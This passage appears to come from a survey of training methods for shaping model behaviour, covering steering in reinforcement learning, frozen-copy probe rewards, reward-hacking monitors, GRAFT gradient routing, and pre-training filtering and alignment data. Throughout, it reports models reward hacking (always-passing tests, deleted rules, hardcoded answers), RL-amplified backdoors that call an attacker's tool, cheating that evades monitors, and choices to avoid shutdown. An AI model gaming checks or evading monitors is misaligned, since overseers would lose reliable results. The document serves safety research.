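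Of the four subject-specific behaviours, only the invented links responded to the intervention. A program can find and count these links in the text, as it can with the goblins.

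## Reinforcement learning with altered rollouts, feature rewards and separated parameters

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as rollouts, and the data change as the model does. A developer therefore cannot read the data before training starts, as they could with a fine-tuning dataset. An edit can change which rollouts the model produces, how they are rewarded, or which parameters are updated on them.

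### How a trait becomes more common

Many developers use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout's advantage is calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the model flatters the user in every rollout, a reward for candour is the same for all of them, so every advantage is zero and that prompt does not train the model to be more candid.

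On 3 December, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research released Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They argue in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that developers need to identify these pressures to deal with the root cause of a misaligned trait. They also want quantitative tests of the mostly qualitative arguments about which traits training will favour.

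The simplest such pressure is a difference in reward. Suppose a share p of rollouts shows a trait, and these earn r₁ on average while the rest earn r₀. The reweighting formula given earlier implies that a small training step of size η changes p by about

η · p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

The reward gap determines whether the trait spreads, but the speed also depends on how common the trait already is (p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.002 at p = 0.2%, so with the same reward gap the rare trait spreads about 125 times more slowly at first.

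Ordinary gradient training can favour common behaviour even more than this. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and a small calculation shows one way they can arise. Suppose a model opens its replies in one of three ways, with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 89%. The first two openings earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.11. If the model keeps a separate score for each opening, training changes each score in proportion to the opening's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.089 for the first opening and 0.0089 for the second, so the first opening's score rises ten times as much even though both earn the same reward.

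*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found a similar selection among reasoning styles. Each style's success rate stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning, and the model improved mainly by using the more successful styles more often. If one style succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, using the first on 80% of problems instead of 20% raises overall accuracy from 48% to 72%, even though the model is no better at either style.

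Reinforcement learning can still make a rare trait common. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside tool that an attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on at most 0.2% of inputs. The tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training. Even a rise from 0.2% to 40% multiplies the odds by more than 300. On new kinds of input, the rate reached 13–30%.

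The scale of current training also makes rare behaviour easier to find. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites a model called Beam whose reinforcement learning used more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks. A behaviour that appears once in a million rollouts would appear about 100 times in such a run. The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reasoning about how to get reward starts out very rare but dominates after training if the tasks are varied enough.

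### Steering as a source of rare rollouts

A developer can use steering to make a rare behaviour more common in rollouts. Steering changes the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and a modest change in a score can have a large effect on a rare choice. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting to check its work, and a steering vector raises the score of that choice by 5 relative to the alternatives. The odds rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the probability becomes 13%. The chance that at least one rollout in a group of 16 includes a check rises from 1.6% to 89%, so training can usually compare the rewards of rollouts with and without one.

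The developer could use the steered rollouts directly in reinforcement learning, as a form of exploration. They could also use a steered rollout as one side of a preference pair. For example, a candid reply written with the flattery vector subtracted could be paired with the flattering reply that the same model writes without steering. Or the developer could fine-tune the unsteered model to imitate the best steered rollouts, which moves the effect of the vector into the weights.

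*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a broader case for intervening in exploration, which determines the behaviours and motivations that the reward function evaluates. Motivations here are the high-level features that drive the model's choice of words. Two rollouts can reach the same correct answer, one by reasoning about the problem and the other by reasoning about what the grader wants. A reward for the answer can't distinguish them, but a developer who has a direction for either kind of reasoning can at least change how often each appears in the rollouts being rewarded.

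### When one model writes and another learns

The steered model writes the rollouts, but the developer wants to train the model that remains when the steering is off. Call their policies μ and π. To work out from the steered rollouts what π would have earned on average, the developer has to weight each rollout y by

w = π(y)/μ(y),

which is the product of one probability ratio for each token. If the unsteered model finds each token only 0.9 times as likely as the steered model does, a rollout of 200 tokens gets a weight of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

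| Ratio per token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁹² |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The ratio per token is a geometric mean, so the same value might arise if steering changes a few tokens a great deal and leaves most almost unchanged.

The average of w under the steered policy is exactly 1, provided that μ can produce everything that π can. If almost every rollout has a weight near zero, a tiny number must have enormous weights to bring the average up to 1. A batch of a few thousand rollouts will almost certainly contain none of these, so its weighted rewards will sum to nearly zero however good the rollouts are. The problem is much worse for long rollouts, such as those of reasoning models, which run to thousands of tokens.

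A common remedy is to treat each token separately and never multiply the ratios together. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the standard GRPO version. With ρ as the ratio for one token and A as the rollout's advantage, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A),

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 in their larger experiments. At ρ = 0.9 the update from each token shrinks by only a tenth, so a 200-token rollout still teaches something.

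But this works badly because the model learns least from the tokens that steering changes most, which are the choices the developer steered for. If the vector raises a token's probability from 1% to 50%, the token's ratio is 0.02. Its update is then 2% of the normal size in a successful rollout, and clipping removes the update entirely in an unsuccessful one.

Refining the ratio can't fix that, because even a perfect correction recovers the update that the unsteered model's own rollouts would have given on average, which is small for a rare trait. Steering lets the developer estimate that update without sampling a million rollouts, but it doesn't make the update larger.

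The developer can instead drop the ratio and imitate the successful steered rollouts with supervised fine-tuning. The training signal is then strongest on the tokens that were least likely under the unsteered model. The model also learns the vector's other effects. For example, Vitenko's vector against needless checking sometimes made a small model switch into Chinese, and a filter based only on final answers would keep some of those rollouts. Training on preference pairs needs no ratio either, because the loss compares the model being trained with its own starting point, but it carries the same risk. The sycophancy vector that reduced agreement with true statements would have produced pairs that reward disagreeing with them.

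On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by having the unsteered model write the rollout, while the steered model acts as a teacher that gives its own probabilities at each token. Lambert lists a version with several teachers in the training of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, though those teachers are trained specialists rather than steered copies. The method limits exploration, because the teacher cannot encourage a behaviour, such as checking work, that the unsteered model never begins.

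The remaining option is to keep the vector on while the model writes and while it learns, so that the ratio starts at 1, and to remove it after training. This applies preventative steering to reinforcement learning, and it is better suited to preventing a model from learning a trait than to teaching it one. Because the vector already supplies the trait, a developer who steered towards checking throughout training might find that the model stops checking once the vector is removed. Steering towards a fault, such as cheating, makes more sense, and Ward and colleagues tested this.

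They also describe recontextualization, which creates the mismatch on purpose. The model generates its rollouts under a normal prompt, and an inoculation prompt appears only when the weights are updated.

### A reward read from a frozen copy

If only the reward is altered, the model still writes its own rollouts, so the problem of the ratio doesn't arise. But it is hard to find a reward for qualities that no program can check. A program can test code, for example, but it can't detect an invented date in a biography. A probe might be able to detect one if the model's activations differ when it makes something up.

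One risk is that the model learns to score well on the probe but keeps hallucinating. How easily this happens depends on how the probe is connected to training.

If the developer sends gradients through the probe, those gradients show how to change each activation to lower the score. Training can then shift the activations along the probe's direction while later layers compensate, so the text stays the same. Goodfire concedes that naive versions of this approach fail in this way. If the probe's score is used only in the reward, no gradient passes through the probe, but the model's activations can still drift, because rollouts whose activations happen to score lower get a higher reward.

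Goodfire's work on hallucinations closes off this route by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model:

1. The model in training writes a rollout.
2. A copy from before the training reads the finished text.
3. The probe reads the copy's activations and scores the text for hallucination.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward.

Suppose a reply with a false date scores 3, and training shifts the model's activations until a probe on them would give the same words a 1. The score comes from the frozen copy, whose activations haven't changed, so it is still 3. The model can get a better reward only by writing something different.

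McGrath says that the method performed well at removing hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. He calls it surprising that the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's activations, even though it had not been fitted to them. This suggests that training did not disrupt the internal signal, despite giving the model an incentive to change the score.

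A probe can still be wrong when it runs on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's representations of some false statements may resemble those of true ones, and training will favour any style of writing that has this effect. Goodfire's result is encouraging because a long run gives a model many chances to find such a style. But it concerns one behaviour, and a probe for something vaguer than hallucination may make more of these errors.

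### Preparing a monitor before the fault appears

A probe needs labelled examples, which are hard to get when the model doesn't yet show the behaviour. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor in advance for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. They then used the monitor after reinforcement learning had changed the model.

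Their method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), reads the sequence of activations up to the current token where an ordinary probe reads one activation. A small network f compresses the sequence at one layer into a short list of numbers, the macrostate z. Another small network T predicts the next macrostate from the current one, and training reduces the error

|T(zₜ) − f(activations up to token t + 1)|.

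This favours a summary that contains enough to predict its own next step, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its molecules. For monitoring, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added labels so that the first number in the macrostate also serves as a hacking score.

The starting model was GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked in their programming environment. A separate language model wrote the training texts, in which a programmer carries out an exploit, considers one and rejects it, or solves the problem without thinking of one. The examples of rejected exploits stop the monitor from reacting to every mention of cheating. They ran the texts through GPT-OSS-20B, trained the monitor on the activations, and froze it.

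The researchers then tested the monitor on a version of the model trained with 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was given a description of the grading software's weaknesses and told not to exploit them, but exploits could earn reward even when the solution was wrong, and the model had come to use them often. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one that the researchers' rules classed as hacked. It also flagged 14 others, and a judge model found exploit-related reasoning in ten of them. In one of the ten, the model had chosen an exploit, but the response ended before it submitted any code.

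The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.995 on single tokens, meaning a randomly chosen hacking token outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one 99.5% of the time. It outperformed a linear probe and a difference of means made from the same texts. The test leaves out passages where the model only considers hacking, which are probably the hardest to judge.

A version of RET trained without labels gives some idea of how hacking develops. In one example, the task was to write a number as a sum of six numbers that use only the digits 0, 4 and 7. The response's macrostates moved from mathematical reasoning and checking examples to reasoning about the grader, and then to building an object that counts as equal to any answer. On average across the hacked responses, the macrostates moved towards the hacking clusters before the first token the judge had marked, so it might be possible to intervene before the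 model writes the exploit.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to change rollouts too. They shifted the activations in the direction that lowers the hacking score, and detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero. Every answer that was already honest and correct remained so, but more responses ended without an answer. In one example, the model stopped using the exploit, but its honest code still failed some tests.

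They then used the monitor to guide reinforcement learning in the environment that had taught the model to hack. Hacking stayed near zero, even when they trained for twice as long, and more solutions to new problems passed the tests without hacking than after unguided training. Editing during training worked better here than steering alone, which can block the exploit but doesn't teach the model to solve the problem. The method still requires someone to anticipate the fault and describe it well enough to write the training texts.

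### Does training on a signal spoil it as a check?

Some people in AI safety call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". They worry that if developers penalise whatever any interpretability tool detects, the surviving faults will be those it can't detect, and the developers will lose a way to find out that something is wrong.

Part of this happens even if the model never learns to evade detection. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements in a test, and a probe catches 90. Training on the probe's score then removes 80% of the statements the probe catches and none of those it misses. That leaves 28 false statements, of which the probe catches 18. Training has reduced false statements by 72%, but the probe's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 64%, and a developer who judged progress by the probe alone would think the reduction was 80%.

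Evasion makes things worse, because the hacks that the detector misses can become more common. Ward and colleagues showed this when they penalised hacks using a monitor that could recognise only one type. That type vanished, but an undetected type spread to about 26% of rollouts. Their monitor was a simple rule applied to the model's output. A good probe should miss fewer hacks, but using any detector in the reward still pushes the model towards the hacks it misses.

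Freezing the copy of the model that the probe reads answers only part of the objection. It prevents the model being trained from lowering its score by rearranging its activations, but that model can still learn to produce faults the probe misses. The evidence that the probe still worked on the trained model is more relevant because it directly addresses the detection rate. A developer can repeat that test during a run by independently labelling a fresh sample of rollouts and counting the faults the probe misses.

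McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. This should work to the extent that the two sets fail in different cases. Two probes fitted to the same labelled texts would probably miss many of the same problems, so the test tools need to use different data or a different kind of method. If the developer keeps changing the training until the test tools find no problems, those tools become part of the training and no longer provide a separate test.

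Another defence, which Goodfire relies on, is that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply differs from penalising a detected thought, because detection never lowers the model's reward. This distinction is hard to assess for activations and SAE features, but Ward and colleagues tested a similar idea in which the detector decides which parameters learn from a rollout.

### GRAFT: putting the cheating where it can be deleted

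Their method is called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. The weights of the original model stay frozen. The researchers add two equal sets of new neurons to the MLP block of every layer, a "retain" adapter for the wanted behaviour and a "forget" adapter for the unwanted behaviour. Training then runs as follows:

1. The model writes rollouts for the target task with both adapters switched on.
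2. The monitor flags the hacks that it can recognise. It doesn't change their reward.
3. An unflagged rollout updates both adapters. A flagged rollout updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. In a separate "anchor" environment, where hacking isn't possible, the model works with only the retain adapter switched on, and only that adapter learns.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

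The doubling compensates for blocking one of two equal adapters, which halves the total update from a flagged rollout. Without it, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, so the monitor would in effect penalise detected hacks and training would favour undetected ones.

GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the average reward used to compute advantages. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and an honest success, each with a reward of 1, and an honest failure with a reward of 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so before scaling the honest success has an advantage of +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter learns from only these two, so on balance they would discourage its current behaviour. Without the flagged rollouts, the average is 0.5 and the two advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

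The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number game. Given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the model has to find an expression that uses each number once, such as 44 + 19 + 35. It returns a solution file and a test file, and earns the reward if its solution passes its own test. It can therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule that each number must be used once, or swapping the problem for an easier one. The monitor recognised only the first kind of cheating. To make exploration more consistent, the researchers had already fine-tuned the model so that it cheated 4.7% of the time.

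With no defence, the model learned to write trivial tests on most rollouts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the model's ability to solve tasks honestly fell far below its starting level. A reward penalty removed the trivial tests, but at every penalty size it led the model to delete the rule about reusing numbers. A developer monitoring only for trivial tests might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

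Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced the cheating without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. The steering vector came from the difference between hacked and honest rollouts.

Deleting the forget adapter cut the GRAFT model's cheating from up to 38% of rollouts to 1.6%. On a version of the game that allows no cheating, the model solved 79.2% of the problems, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning, although the paper elsewhere reports a gain of roughly 16 points. When the researchers trained the two adapters the same way but without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of rollouts after deletion.

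They also tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, altered to allow similar kinds of cheating. The hack columns add up all the kinds of cheating they counted.

| Training on the number game | HumanEval score | HumanEval hacks | LeetCode score | LeetCode hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 1.4% | 28.7% | 11.5% |
| No defence | 44.6% | 29.2% | 19.5% | 62.9% |
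| Reward penalty | 70.7% | 7.4% | 25.5% | 39.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 61.1% | 6.0% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Preventative steering | 36.3% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 42.6% |
| GRAFT without routing | 72.5% | 3.0% | 29.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT | 68.9% | 1.2% | 31.3% | 9.9% |

Preventative steering did poorly here, although it stopped most of the spread of misalignment in the fine-tuning experiments. Reward hacking in this game may be harder to capture in a single direction than malice, because it takes several forms and depends on the test file's contents. The method also held back learning in Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning test, so both poor results may have the same cause.

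A model trained only on GRAFT's anchor environment, which consisted of LeetCode problems, did better than GRAFT on both HumanEval (75.1%) and LeetCode (46.4%), and cheated even less. It improved only slightly at the number game, though, so the anchor doesn't explain GRAFT's gain there. When the researchers made cheating possible on only half of the game's prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. A developer who can make cheating impossible on some prompts may therefore not need GRAFT.

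### Why undetected cheating can disappear too

The monitor never flagged the hacks that deleted the rule or swapped the problem, so training on them could update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the adapter learned so little from these hacks.

In the number game, the undetected hacks hardly ever appeared. Once a model earns full reward by writing trivial tests, deleting a rule has little or no advantage because it earns no more. A penalty encourages the other hacks by removing the reward for the easy one.

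The forget adapter may also work like an inoculation prompt. If what it learns from detected hacks also makes undetected hacks more likely, those rollouts change the retain adapter less. Finally, an undetected hack may mostly strengthen hacking features that the forget adapter already contains, so that little of the update goes elsewhere. The researchers call their evidence for this last idea weak.

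The forget adapter had learned something more general than one way of cheating. With it switched on, the model cheated on 39.6% of the LeetCode problems, usually by writing the expected answers into its code, a method that is impossible in the number game. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the adapter barely changed the rate of cheating, and deleting it lowered the model's score by 3 to 7 points because it held some of what the model needed for honest work.

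### The anchor and other limits

The anchor environment addresses a mismatch like the one that affects steered rollouts. The model generates text and is trained with both adapters on, but users get it with only one. Without the anchor, training never directly improves the version users get.

In the number game, the anchor made no significant difference. The model solved 77.8% of the problems without it and cheated on 0.4%. But Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simpler environments, where the anchor was often essential. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting level in a third.

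In one of these environments, the model answers simple questions and earns a bonus for using an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed" when the question is about colour. The monitor doesn't recognise "indeed", so a penalty for flagged answers teaches the model to use that word every time, as in "a banana is indeed yellow". GRAFT avoided this kind of shift in all six environments, and models trained with it cheated less than those trained with any other method tested. In these tests the anchor was the same environment with a penalty for flagged rollouts, so the retain adapter had some exposure to the monitor.

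Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. GRAFT fails completely when the model cheats so often that no honest rollouts are left, because it leaves the reward unchanged and so does nothing to bring them back. In one version of a sorting task, this stopped the model from learning to sort. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting worthwhile on at least some prompts.

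A larger test used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. Half of the recorded programming sessions in the training data contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When explicitly prompted to hack on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model hacked on none of them. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. Without such a prompt, nearly every method hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the differences between methods were unclear. The researchers ran each method once, and they note that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't always desirable.

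Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, stress that their experiments cover small models and simple monitors. All the monitors in the reinforcement learning tests use the model's output rather than its activations, so GRAFT needs no interpretability tool. A probe or a RET score could replace the monitor, which would let a developer use an internal signal without putting it in the reward. The probe or score would still have to detect enough of the fault for the forget adapter to learn the rest.

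## Pre-training experiments as the comparison

GRAFT starts from a finished model and collects its cheating in neurons that a developer can delete. Developers can also intervene earlier, while the network is still learning to predict ordinary text. They can remove documents from the pre-training corpus or add newly written ones. They can leave the corpus unchanged and control which parameters learn from which documents. They can also build a network around a list of labelled concepts and train it to use them from the start.

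### Obstacles to editing by feature

The direction in a model's activations that represents flattery forms gradually during pre-training, and later updates can move it. A probe fitted after 100 billion tokens may therefore measure something else after 400 billion. The developer would have to retest the probe on a model that can't yet hold the conversations in which flattery appears.

One way around this is to take the labels from another model that has already been trained. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used features from a trained 9-billion-parameter model to choose text for much smaller ones. They list using a model's own representations to steer its pre-training as a direction for future work.

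Pre-training trials also take a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the final pre-training run took about 1,600 times as many GPU-hours as preference training. Academic experiments use smaller models but still need substantial compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours on each 6.9-billion-parameter model and could not repeat the runs with different random seeds because of the compute required.

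Even at the end of a pre-training run, a developer can't be sure whether the edit will make the model behave better or worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AI systems to one model's training text. Straight after pre-training, this model chose harmful actions more often than an unedited model, but it chose them less often after both had gone through the same post-training.

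### Keeping a subject out of the corpus

Developers also filter preference data, which Bhalla and colleagues treat as another way of explaining away a concept. Filtering in pre-training, however, usually aims to keep the model from learning about a whole subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of two filters dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in pre-training and 9.4% in the mid-training stage that followed. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged mid-training documents and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing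 as the training.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on a test where they rated each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that also works on activations. Circuit breaking trains small adapters until the activations for dangerous text are at right angles to their original directions, while keeping the activations for harmless text unchanged. Before any attacks, the two methods did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the separately rated answers.

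The two approaches differed when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as it took to undo the post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

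Ten thousand fine-tuning steps are not many for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be finding good data, and note that the dataset and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker can also avoid training by pasting a relevant passage into the prompt. The filtered models could use the answers in the passage, while circuit breaking mostly prevented this. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a pasted passage.

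Whole documents are a coarse unit for this work. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% when it catches 98% of the target documents, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version the model reads a medical token but does not learn to predict it. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. They chose the tokens with an SAE:

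1. They collected about 600 features of the model Gemma 2 9B whose descriptions concerned medicine.
2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than average (by four standard deviations).
3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that "insert the catheter" counts as a whole.
4. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus, because running Gemma and its SAE over everything would have cost too much.

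This largely counts as expert-guided editing of pre-training, since a person names a concept and SAE features determine which tokens the model learns from. But the SAE was not essential, because classifiers trained on Claude's labels of whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse as filters.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a loss of training compute. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but not measurably worse at more distant subjects. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

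They too compared filtering with a post-training method. RMU fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations move towards a random direction on forbidden text and stay the same on other text. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after placeholder filtering as after RMU. The factor was 3 when filtering left the medical tokens in the model's input, and 1.5 for document filtering.

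After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it had never learned medicine, and its refusals of other questions did not rise notably. It probably learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That doesn't help it separate topics within medicine, and probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who later wanted to allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other would therefore have difficulty, and Rathi and Radford themselves call pre-training filtering "a blunt instrument".

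### Giving a subject its own parameters

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. Gradient routing, the idea behind GRAFT, can reduce this problem, but the developer has to choose in advance which part of the network will hold knowledge of the unwanted subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method for training networks from scratch, compares this choice to choosing a network's architecture, which is done by intuition and then trial and error.

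Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the tokens. In every layer they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Training treated three groups of articles differently:

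| Articles | While the model reads | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole network is on | The reserved part only |
| A random 10% of the others | The reserved part is off | Everything else |
| The remaining 90% | The whole network is on | The whole network |

The second group trains the model to work without the reserved part, which the researchers delete after training. The third group includes any biology the labels missed, for instance in articles about medicine. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology tends to update it more than it updates the rest of the model, which partly maintains the separation.

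In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured leakage, which is how much a model retains from unlabelled text after the deletion. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model kept as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but this is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

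On Wikipedia, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general ability, but it also slowed general learning by 5–6%. Relearning the biology took 50 steps of fine-tuning after RMU and 350 after masking. It also took 350 steps after a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology.

Masking also produces two models from one pre-training run, since the developer can keep a copy that still has the reserved part and give trusted users, such as medical researchers, access to it. With filtering, producing the second model would require another run or further training on the missing text.

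### Adding text about how an AI behaves

All these experiments remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, than for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no specific knowledge. They found that models trained by another team on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Flattery is also a tendency, and it would be hard to keep out of a corpus because it occurs in reviews, letters, dialogue and many other kinds of text.

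Tice and colleagues studied a tendency directly, and compared removing text with adding it. Each question in their test describes a situation and offers the model two actions. One is harmful but tempting for an AI with its own goals, for example because it avoids a shutdown or gains resources. For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote thousands of news stories, papers, film plots and other documents about an AI in a similar position. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. When added, either set made up about 1% of the training text. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

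| Text in pre-training and mid-training | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the pre-training data helped, so filtering can affect a tendency when the relevant text is easy to identify. Adding examples of good AI behaviour helped much more. Many of these examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model learns about both the temptation and the refusal.

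The second column is reassuring because the documents could have taught the model the answers to the first set of questions. But both sets use the same two-choice format, and a model that picks the right action from two options may not take it in a long task.

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on data from Olmo 3. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unedited model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%, so the effect of pre-training persisted through an ordinary post-training recipe. However, the safety examples in that recipe mostly concerned toxic requests and misuse, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might have removed the difference, so the result doesn't show that pre-training is the better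 stage for changing that behaviour.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the model trained on the good examples. One model trained on them throughout, about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Another trained on 500 million tokens of them in a short extra round of text prediction after mid-training. After post-training, the first made harmful choices 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the extra round takes about 36 H100-hours, compared with 20,000 for a full run. Average scores on seven general tests fell from 49% to 47% with late examples and to 45% with examples throughout.

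Most of the benefit came from an edit that a developer can apply to an existing base model and try again the next day if it fails. Tice and colleagues report that the edit did not help with emergent misalignment, and they regard inoculation prompting and steering during fine-tuning as the best defences against it.

### Toxic text that makes steering work better

Conversely, adding bad text on purpose can make a later edit more precise. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed set of about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25%.

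They reason that because a network packs many concepts into few dimensions, the direction for a concept that is rare in the training text may lie close to that of something unrelated. They measure this entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between the concept's direction and any other. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a direction for informal speech, steering the model 10 units away from toxicity also shifts it 8 units away from informal speech. At 0.4, the unwanted shift is 4 units. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 features, entanglement dropped sharply when the researchers gave a rare feature more training data.

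The researchers used a probe on each attention head of the Olmo models to detect toxicity. The model trained with 25% toxic text had more heads where the probe was highly accurate. They then steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes in each model away from toxicity during text generation. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for replies to two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

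| Pre-training text | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model steered at the same strength, and its loss was almost the same. On the Toxigen prompts, it was even less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, which had lost far more general ability. Strong steering is much less attractive for the 4chan model, because it raises the loss to 3.23, which means noticeably worse text.

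Adding toxic text to pre-training helped some other post-training methods more than others. After preference training, the Toxigen score was 38.9 with clean pre-training and 27.5 with 10% toxic text. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, the advantage began to shrink above 10% toxic text, and the best share could well differ for a larger model or another trait.

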